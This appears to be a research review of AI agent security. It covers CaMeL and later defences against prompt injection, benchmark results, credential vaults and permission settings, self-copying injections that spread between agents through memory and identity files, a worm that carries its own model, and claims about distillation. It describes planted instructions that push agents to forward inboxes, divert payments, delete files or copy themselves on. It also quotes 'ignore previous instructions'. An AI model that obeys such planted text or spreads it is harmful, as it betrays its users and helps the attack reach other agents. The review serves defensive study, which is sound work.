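Now suppose an attacker inserts text into Priya's message. In it, the attacker instructs the agent to forward Maya's inbox, gives the attacker's own address as Priya's new one, and changes the meeting time.

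The instruction to forward the inbox fails even if the quarantined model tries to follow it, because that model can't send anything. The planning model never receives the message, so the program it writes has no forwarding step.

The quarantined model may return the false address as Priya's, and the program would then invite the attacker. Splitting the work between two models doesn't prevent this, but the tags can. They record that the address came from the body of an email, so a rule that invitees' addresses must come from Maya's contacts or her own request would block the invitation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses a changed recipient as an example of what CaMeL is designed to stop.

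The false time gets through, because Maya asked the agent to take the time from the message.

CaMeL has to plan before it reads, so its planning model can't easily write a safe program for requests like "do whatever Priya's email asks", where the steps depend on the email's contents. Each rule also checks only one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts, which can enforce requirements such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens.

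Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that some operations in CaMeL's interpreter lose a value's tags, so untrusted data can be treated as trusted. They built an alternative interpreter with a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of error.

The protection can also fail when agents pass data to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL-protected agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary. The notifications agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so it treated the planted text as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions, where the next planning model can't see it.

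### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the most common benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel settings. It hides malicious instructions in the material the agent reads, then scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. According to Singh and Srinivasa's summary of CaMeL's original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

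In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer results from testing five models on a version of AgentDojo they had adapted for teams of agents. They ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the results show only the effect of planning before reading. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and to zero with the separate channel for data.

Most of that improvement came from older models. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. Even without CaMeL, attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and GPT-5.5 resisted them all. These results are weak evidence that strong models no longer need the defence, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and well known. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every leading model evaluated. CaMeL has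 an advantage against such attackers because its quarantined model has no tools, however an attack is worded.

On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Adding rules about data lowers task completion further. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, three times each. It completed 66.7% of runs with the rules off and 37.5% with them on. Among the attacked runs that finished, 1 of 240 attacks succeeded with the rules off and 0 of 231 with them on.

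The rules reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped perhaps one attack, but this test probably understates their value. About two-thirds of the attacks required an action that the agent's plan would not normally contain, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop them. In the one attack that succeeded, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the agent wrote a plan that could use any of its tools if the file called for them. An attacker who knew that CaMeL was running without rules could exploit plans like this one, or change data such as the account number in a payment the user had requested.

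The rules block so many tasks because some legitimate tasks depend on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, the account number has to come from that file, so a rule against paying account numbers found in files makes the task impossible. In practice, the system could ask the user to confirm the payment. AgentDojo counts such cases as failures, so it overstates how many tasks would be lost, but it also doesn't measure the extra work of confirming.

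Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, handles this by letting the planning model decide in advance which untrusted values the task needs. With its rules on, it completed 75% of banking runs using GPT-5.2. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Written rules and other successors

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach that leaves the agent's design unchanged. It places a list of rules between the agent and its tools, and by default it blocks anything the list doesn't allow. For example, one rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice.

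A language model writes the first list of permissions from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then determines whether the new list would allow anything the old one didn't. If it would, the change needs approval. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect immediately. A malicious email might lead the model to propose a rule for forwarding Maya's inbox, but the solver would detect that the rule expands the agent's permissions, so it would need approval.

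*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) also restricts what the agent can see. For instance, a trusted program stores the full invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. When the agent proposes sending the invoice to someone, approval applies to that exact request, so changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval.

A much cruder defence, reported in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), does surprisingly well. A model filters the agent's tools by reading the request and keeping only those the agent will need.

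| System | AgentDojo test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 with rules off; 0 of 231 with rules on | 66.7% with rules off; 37.5% with rules on |
| RANDORI | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 75% |
| Progent | All settings, GPT-4o | 39.9% undefended; 1.0% defended | 79.4% undefended; 76.3% defended |
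| SecureClaw | All settings, GPT-4o mini | 31.5% undefended; 0.6% defended | 70.1% undefended; 60.8% defended |
| Tool filter | 76 test tasks | 6.5% defended | 67.1% undefended; 69.7% defended |

The models and tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares two of them on the same set of tasks. Progent scored 93.7% for utility and blocked 88.4% of attacks, while CaMeL scored 31.0% and blocked 99.3%. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, but it fits the other evidence that CaMeL gives up more useful work for stronger protection. Giving up that work could make sense for an agent that moves large sums of money, but Progent's rules or even the tool filter seem more sensible for one that books meetings.

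Muruaga's test is harsher because the test software inserted the attacker's action itself, straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the attack didn't depend on fooling a model. Restrictions on combinations reduced successful data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four settings. Tying actions to the stated task reduced harmful changes to data from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

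### Keys the model never sees

None of these limits help if the agent reveals a key and someone uses it elsewhere. When a user pastes a key into a chat, copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, memory files and any code the model writes. The alternative is to keep the key in a vault. The model specifies a connection by name, such as "GitHub", and a separate program adds the key to the outgoing request only if it is going to the web address registered for that connection.

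In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested such a vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code inside the agent's environment and looked for the key in its settings, common file locations and outgoing requests. They also contacted unrelated services to see whether the vault would send them the key. All 16 checks had the expected result. A request to GitHub worked, and the key didn't turn up anywhere it shouldn't.

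The researchers work for Corvic, the company that makes the vault, and the 16 checks are a functional test rather than a serious attempt to break in. They didn't test redirected requests, for example. They do report that a connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request.

A vault also doesn't narrow what a key allows. A fooled agent can still ask it to make a valid request to delete Maya's files. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk from excessive permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it. The scores are their own judgments, but the small difference makes sense. A vault also gathers many keys in one place, and the Drift thieves got hundreds of companies' tokens from a single provider.

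### Which agent is acting, and for whom

A service can give an agent its own scope only if it can tell the agent apart from other programs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If the invoice agent shares a key with the payroll software, the accounting service can't restrict one without restricting the other. Otsuka and colleagues also find that OAuth handles a single hand-over of permission well but offers no standard way to manage a longer chain of hand-overs.

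Identifying an agent doesn't establish who asked it to act. In Kodathala's system, each user message carries a cryptographic signature, and every action must refer to the latest signed message. An email claiming that Maya has approved an action has no such signature, so it can't authorize that action.

Kodathala applied this to nine incidents from a two-week study in which researchers tried to misuse live agents. The system blocked all nine, while a set of rules without the identity check blocked four. It helps most when the attacker pretends to be someone else. It helps less when Maya has just sent a real request and Priya's email changes what the agent does with it, because the agent still acts with Maya's authority.

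### Permissions in consumer agents

OpenAI launched Dots in September to compete with Meta's Muse, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A dot is a personal agent that keeps working between conversations. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When it has no task, it uses read-only tools to look for ways to help. This is a sensible default, since the user isn't there to notice a mistake. But the agent may still read a malicious email in the background and act on it later with more powerful tools.

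OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what the agent can do on its own and can pause it at any time. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that some menus shorten to "Allow read", "Allow low-risk" and "Allow all". Actions that may need extra review include sending messages, deleting files, changing security settings and spending money.

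These levels mainly separate kinds of action, so Maya can't use them to specify that the agent may invite only Priya or read only this week's messages. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI partly makes up for this by advising users to enable only the apps a task needs and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything."

Purchases have tighter limits. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) explains that the wallet replaces the user's card details with a payment token. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI intends to let agents handle more of the purchase process themselves over time.

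*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the wallet to US subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, and that Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager. An ordinary login usually lets an agent do everything the user can do on the site. OpenAI then has to set any narrower limit, because the website may not detect that an agent is using the account.

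OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that a workplace agent needs a person's approval by default before it changes anything, but whoever builds the agent can loosen this requirement.

### When people stop reading approval requests

People grant too much access partly because broad access is easier to set up and rarely causes an immediate problem. Kenney and colleagues cite studies that found overly broad privileges among servers that connect agents to outside tools. The previous section described owners of leaked keys who misjudged what those keys allowed, which suggests that many people don't know how much access they have granted.

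If an agent must ask for approval before each risky action, the person reviewing its requests may get too many and start approving them without reading. Suppose an agent asks Maya 50 times a day. She reads one request in five and spots 90% of the malicious ones she reads, so she stops only 18% of malicious requests. If rules dealt with 94% of the requests automatically, she would get three a day. If she read all three, she would stop 90% of the malicious ones that reached her.

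The 94% is taken from Progent's AgentDojo test, in which only 6% of proposed rule changes needed approval. Shi and colleagues also compared two extreme kinds of user. No attacks succeeded when a person carefully reviewed the rules, and 1.0% succeeded when software approved every change. On this benchmark, even a user who approves everything keeps most of the protection, because the original rules already block most attacks.

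The two extremes don't measure fatigue in real people, who may start out careful and become careless after a month. An attacker might also wait for a busy moment or make a malicious request look routine. To judge a request, Maya needs to see details such as the recipient and the full message, which "Allow this app to send email?" doesn't show. SecureClaw's approvals also prevent the agent from changing the message after she approves it.

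### Harm inside the permitted scope

An agent can still do the wrong thing with the permissions it needs, even if those permissions are perfectly enforced. The false meeting time in Priya's email is a minor example, and the two attacks that succeeded against RANDORI were more serious. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Blocking the payment would also have blocked the user's real request. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and considered it outside their system's scope.

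Benchmarks can miss harm that an agent's permissions allow. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into checks on an agent's actions, reports that no attacks succeeded in AgentDojo's banking tasks by the benchmark's own measure. But some injected instructions still diverted payments to other people the user had paid before. The rules allowed payments to known recipients, and AgentDojo counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's original goal.

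An attacker may not need a forbidden action or a false value. Shi and colleagues describe a seller who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product over equally valid options. The user asked for a purchase, the shop is legitimate and the price is within the limit, so the purchase satisfies every rule.

Spending limits can at least keep such losses small if they cap the total. If Maya's agent may spend up to €100 per payment, an attacker who diverts 50 payments can get up to €5,000. With a daily limit of €200, the attacker gets at most €200 a day. Muruaga's design applies the same idea to chains of agents by passing on the amount already used, so handing the work to another agent doesn't reset the limit.

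## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

Almost every useful agent is allowed to save notes and send messages. Those two permissions are enough for an injected instruction to spread if it includes a command to pass it on to other agents.

### Messages, shared files and memory

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices and write letters, and a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to favour that supplier and to repeat the instruction in every letter the agent writes. The agent saves the instruction in its memory file as though it were company policy. A week later, an employee asks the agent for a letter to another firm, and the agent includes the instruction. The other firm's agent reads the letter, saves the instruction in its own memory and adds it to the letters it writes. The two agents never contact each other directly, and the people who send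 and open the letter do nothing unusual.

The instruction lasts through that week because it is stored in the memory file. A language model retains nothing from one session to the next except what the agent's software loads. Many programs load the same few files at every start, such as a file of notes and an "identity file" that sets out the agent's character and goals. An instruction in a chat message usually disappears when the session ends, but one in a startup file is loaded every time alongside the owner's instructions, and the model cannot reliably identify who wrote it.

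In the first demonstration, Morris II (2024), researchers made prompts that copied themselves between AI email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), those assistants automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved it when writing new messages, which carried the prompt to the next inbox.

### A coding team with one infected member

Morris II relied on software that stored and retrieved text automatically. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would also pass on ideas that other agents had persuaded them to adopt. They gave six agents 30 turns each on a shared coding project and infected one through its starting instructions. The infected agent could only send direct messages, while the other five could also edit files, run commands and keep a private memory file. In one layout the infected agent could message the whole team, and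 in the other it could message only one teammate, who could message the rest.

The researchers tried two mostly harmless ideas (the welfare of whales and of AI systems) and two harmful ones (world dominance by one country and the supremacy of AI over humans). They found effective wordings by having a language model rewrite the infected agent's instructions over several generations and keeping the versions that spread best.

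At the end of a run, each clean agent received a message that its context was about to disappear and had one last turn to write in its memory file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3 for how clearly it advocated the idea. Only a 3 counted as an infection, so an agent that discussed whales for 30 turns but recorded only its coding work counted as clean.

The harmless ideas spread in every model, except that DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write AI welfare into its memory. AI supremacy spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was low in the second layout because the idea usually didn't spread beyond the one teammate it could reach.

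### A chain of agents that forget

Agents in a team that talks continuously can keep reminding each other of an idea. To remove this effect, Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a chain of brief meetings. In each meeting, an infected agent and a clean one, each on its own isolated computer, get ten turns each. The software then deletes the conversation and keeps only the files. If the previously clean agent's files now contain the idea and instructions to spread it, that agent then meets a new clean one.

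Researchers can estimate p, the chance that one meeting transmits the infection, by running many meetings between an infected agent and a clean one at each hop. An infected agent that meets n clean agents infects n × p of them on average. This average is its reproduction number, R. The infection grows when R is above 1, which means each infected agent meets more than 1/p clean agents.

Some of the ideas changed a lot along the chain. One began as a claim about American dominance and ended as advice about the type of computer the agents ran on. The infection rate stayed about the same while the original message faded, so later agents were passing on something that no longer served its author's purpose.

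The researchers also tried instructions to perform an action. Four of these, from creating a small advertisement to deleting a user's files, spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku had resisted every harmful ideology, but it could still pass on a harmful action that looked beneficial. A fifth instruction, which involved stealing secrets, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 was immune again, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, even though it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team.

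Where an agent stored the instructions made a large difference:

| Where the infected agent had the instructions | Infected the next agent | Failed because the infected agent didn't pass them on | Failed because the next agent didn't take them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, written by the agent itself | 55% | 23% | 22% |
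| An ordinary file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent sees its identity file at every start, but it may never open an ordinary file or dismiss what it finds there. If each infected agent met three clean ones, R would be about 1.65 for instructions in the identity file and 0.51 for those in ordinary files. Making the identity file read-only could therefore stop an outbreak like this one. But 88% of newly infected agents had used the identity file, and the search had favoured wordings that worked through it. An attacker who couldn't use that file would look for wordings that work from other files.

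Agents with nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Agents with coding tasks spread the instructions less, mostly because they focused on their work and forgot. Telling agents that their messages came from a social network made them more suspicious.

### Would a warning hold?

The most effective defence in *Mind Viruses* was a short paragraph in the agent's identity file. It warned that some agents carry ideas that spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse if asked to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, the action instructions stopped spreading completely. Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own files.

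Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning by running their search for 15 more generations against warned Haiku agents, testing more than 150 new versions. Only one version could make the first hop, which it did about 5% of the time, and none spread further. At that rate, an infected agent would have to meet more than 20 others to keep R above 1, even if later hops were as easy as the first.

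There is good reason to expect some of this protection to last. Every successful version found in the search had to include an explicit request to be copied, because vaguer requests stopped spreading after a few hops, and the warning describes such explicit requests. A defender can also change the warning with much less effort than an attacker needs to run another search.

But 150 versions is a small search. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 development jobs to find instructions that spread reliably among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. It stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. Luna had looked about as resistant as Grok at a comparable stage, so stopping a search early can make a model look safer than it is.

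Attackers also have better search tools than the one in *Mind Viruses*. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find attacks and reports that the company's earlier models are "highly vulnerable" to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that the model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Nobody has published a test of this model against the warning.

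A request to copy can also look much more ordinary than the ones Haiku learned to reject. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-copying injections in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In the simplest case, according to a Chinese trade publication (CBINEWS, 2026, *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*), the agent copied an email because the request looked like a routine formatting rule. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since added self-copying attacks to the training of future models.

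The warning is worth having because it takes very little effort to add and stops crude attacks. It wouldn't be safe to rely on it alone against an attacker with a large budget, particularly if it sits in a file that the agent can edit. A warned agent might also refuse some legitimate requests to do something and tell the next person, which are common in offices. The experiments didn't measure this.

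### ClawWorm and the OpenClaw agents

The agents in *Mind Viruses* ran in a simplified setting modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on a private network. They ran 50 trials for each combination of three infection routes (a web page, an add-on and a direct message), three harmful actions and four models, for a total of 1,800 trials.

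A trial succeeded only if the agent wrote the instructions into its main configuration file, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed the instructions on. This happened in 64.5% of trials. The attacking agent could make up to three attempts, and the average success rate after the first was about 47%.

| Model | Saved the instructions | Acted on them after a restart | Passed them on | All three |
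|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi often saved the instructions but then refused to run the harmful command. Some agents that refused still passed the instructions on, so blocking the harmful command doesn't necessarily stop the instructions from spreading. Add-ons were the most successful route, with an 81% success rate. They worked in 90% of trials even with GLM-5, which was much less susceptible to web pages and messages. In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the instructions in their configuration files after five restarts.

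The researchers followed chains of infection for up to five hops. When an agent had to write out the instructions itself, each retelling tended to make them vaguer and less authoritative, and each hop succeeded 74% of the time. When the instructions were in an add-on, every agent received the same file, and the success rate was 96%. At those rates, four hops in a row would succeed about 30% of the time for retold instructions and 85% of the time for add-ons. Loss of fidelity therefore slows the spread of instructions, but only when a model has to rewrite them.

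Even then, it doesn't always slow the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that in 20-hop runs, some altered versions infected agents more readily than the original, because only the versions that spread stayed in the chain.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also project what would happen among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. If each infected agent contacts five others per round, it infects between 2.0 and 4.2 of them, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the worm would eventually reach every agent even with one contact per round, but this assumes that no owner ever cleans up an infected agent. With one contact per round and the average success rate, an agent reset after one round infects about 0.65 others, and one reset after two infects about 1.3. Fast clean-up could therefore keep R below 1.

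Their test network was also easier to infect than a real one because it had little other traffic that might distract an agent, no people watching, and only default settings. The researchers expect real infections to spread more slowly.

They propose four defences but didn't test them:

- keep text from outside separate from the owner's instructions inside the model's context;
- scan every change to the configuration file and require the owner's digital signature before loading it;
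- have software outside the model check risky actions, as in the previous section;
- review add-ons before publication and run them with limited permissions.

The second looks most useful for limiting spread, because it would catch an infected agent at its next restart even if the model had been fooled.

### Assistants that share only files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a setting closer to the supplier's letter. Each assistant had its own user and private memory and couldn't message the others. Users asked their assistants to read, write and edit documents, some of which then reached other people. The researchers infected one document and ran 36 simulated workplaces and households, twice for each of four models.

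The attacker's goal reached 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three infected documents, it reached 60–80% of Luna assistants. Across the four models, chains extended to eight hops, and assistants infected early passed the goal to 1.3–2.1 others on average.

Much of the spread came from a few documents. Slightly more than half of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single document infected new readers over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Ending an outbreak like this requires finding and removing the infected copies as well as clearing the assistants' memories, because a cleared assistant can read the same document again.

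*Share-Borne AI Virus* found that the instructions degraded each time they were passed from one assistant to the next. The main attack got around this with a server, controlled by the attacker, that repaired the instructions whenever an assistant sent it a document. Defenders can block access to that server by letting assistants contact only approved addresses. The attack would then have to rely on the assistants' own copying.

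A second defence checks each new memory for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. An off-the-shelf classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged four of 24 harmless ones, though a false alarm may only mean asking the user whether to save a note. The attack wasn't designed to evade the classifier, so a determined attacker would probably get some infected memories past it.

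### Keeping stored text out of the model's context

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested whether restricting ordinary permissions could stop this kind of infection. An agent without permission to send messages could still become persistently infected, and one without permission to write files could still pass the instructions on. Removing both permissions stopped the infection but prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

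Their alternative controls the order of events. An attack that lasts needs three steps: the agent writes untrusted text to a file, the software later shows that file to the model, and the model then does something risky. Each step can be legitimate on its own, so the defence tries to break the sequence in four places:

1. It locks the files that define the agent's identity and rules, so the agent can't change them while running.
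2. It refuses to load a working file back into the model's context if the agent has written untrusted text to it. Conventional software can still check the file and report a result such as an error code.
3. It admits new memories only in a fixed format and after a check, which keeps out free-form summaries.
4. After the model reads something from outside, it blocks risky actions such as messaging other agents or changing startup files.

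The rules therefore allow "read, read, write" for working files, but not "read, write, read" if the written text was untrusted. Zha and Wang prove that an attacker's text can't complete the three steps under these rules. The proof assumes that once a model has read untrusted text, the software treats everything the model writes as untrusted until a procedure outside the model clears it.

That assumption makes the guarantee strong but probably makes the agent less useful. For example, if an agent summarises a customer's email in a working file, it can't read its own summary the next day unless something clears it. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked all their attacks on one agent framework without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no task completion rates. Those rates should be measured, because CaMeL, which also tracks untrusted data, completed far fewer banking tasks with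 its data rules on.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and let researchers see whether any of this happens outside a laboratory. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analyses Moltbook's first nine days of data, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

They found 572 strings that looked like keys for online services but didn't establish how many worked. Any that did would need revoking.

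The paper's attack detector flagged 15,915 items, about 3% of all posts and comments by those totals (rounded to 4% in the paper). Only 3.7% of the flagged items were prompt injections, roughly 590 items or 0.1% of everything on the site. A broader search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" found 5,105 matches, or about 1%, though some may have come from agents discussing attacks. Hidden instructions were a small share of the content, but common enough for a busy agent to come across one. At least one was a test that asked agents to reply with a particular word so that its author could see which ones obeyed.

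Attempts to spread an idea from agent to agent don't always succeed. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for ideas that had actually spread this way. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to about 2,000 that seemed intended to spread something, from only about 400 authors.

The most prominent attempt was a request that agents post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation in future posts. Some agents did. But most of the activity came from seven accounts that posted at such regular intervals that one person probably ran them all. When those accounts stopped, the other posts soon stopped too, and the researchers found no agent that had picked up the request from another agent repeating it.

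A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. It had become popular with people, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners told them to. Agents other than the main promoter made fewer than ten posts with its installation instructions.

The researchers also built a local imitation of Moltbook and tried to evolve posts that would spread there. They infected a first agent, but its posts mixed the instructions with so much other material that none infected a second. A version that relied partly on conventional malware spread from one agent to the next about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4, and never with Claude Haiku 4.5.

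*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that self-copying injections are "no longer only a research construct", citing OpenAI's discovery and 506 Moltbook posts with injections aimed at AI readers. According to Cross, OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated actions, and the Moltbook posts are only attempts, so neither is a confirmed outbreak. The laboratory results show that such infections can spread among agents with persistent memory, but the Moltbook searches found no sustained spread between real agents outside the laboratory. Those searches covered only one public site in early 2026 and would have missed anything in private files or email.

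### Worms that run on stolen computers

If a self-copying instruction started to spread among agents that use a commercial model, the company running the model could refuse the agents' requests or limit how many each account can make. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that avoids this control by carrying an openly available language model and running it on the computers it breaks into.

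This worm spreads by finding security flaws in ordinary computers and working out how to attack each one, so it doesn't need to persuade another agent. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4 (61.8% of the network), reaching up to seven generations. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws made public after its model's training data ended.

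The researchers gave every machine a known type of weakness, so the 61.8% isn't an estimate for a well-maintained company network. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide and built in others to contain it.

Network owners still have several controls of their own when the provider's are lost. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists dividing the network into segments, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and installing security updates. These work whichever model the worm uses, but updates have to arrive faster than before because a worm that can read security advisories may attack within days of their publication.

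## Model outputs reused to train other models

Once a developer has trained a second model on a commercial model's answers, the company behind the first model cannot remove what the second one learned. If the developer publishes the second model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), every downloaded copy keeps that learning too. Tools against this practice, called distillation, therefore have to either work while someone is still collecting answers or help establish afterwards where a model's abilities came from.

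### From saved answers to a second model

Suppose a company wants its own small model to get better at analysing sales data. It can use a stronger model as a teacher:

1. It writes thousands of questions about sales data.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards the bad answers.
4. It trains the small model, the "student", to predict each saved answer one token at a time.
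5. It tests the student and writes more questions about whatever the student still gets wrong.

In step four, software measures the student's error on each token as −ln(p), where p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. If p is 10%, the error is 2.3. If training raises p to 50%, the error falls to 0.69. Saved reasoning is valuable because the student learns the steps as well as the conclusion.

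Even a small collection of model outputs can be useful for training another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

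Outputs for training another model can be collected with ordinary requests, because a good training example is a good answer to a sensible question. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example, similar to prompts Anthropic saw, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete, transparent reasoning. Any analyst might write that prompt. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

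### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In that post, published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the collection targeted coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria. Such grades can guide a student model's training without supplying text for it to copy.

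Anthropic detected MiniMax's collection while it was still happening. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified all three with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

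In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised Alibaba's total considerably and accused seven companies in all:

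| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
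| SenseTime | – | No count |

The periods differ, and better detection may explain part of the increase, so the table doesn't measure how fast the practice grew.

The September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's replies and saving exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One engineer's requests contained live credentials from several large Chinese companies. If the account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek repurposed these customers' data along with Claude's answers.

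When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime too.

### Accusations from other labs and governments

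OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google gave a much smaller example, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini (Lawfare).

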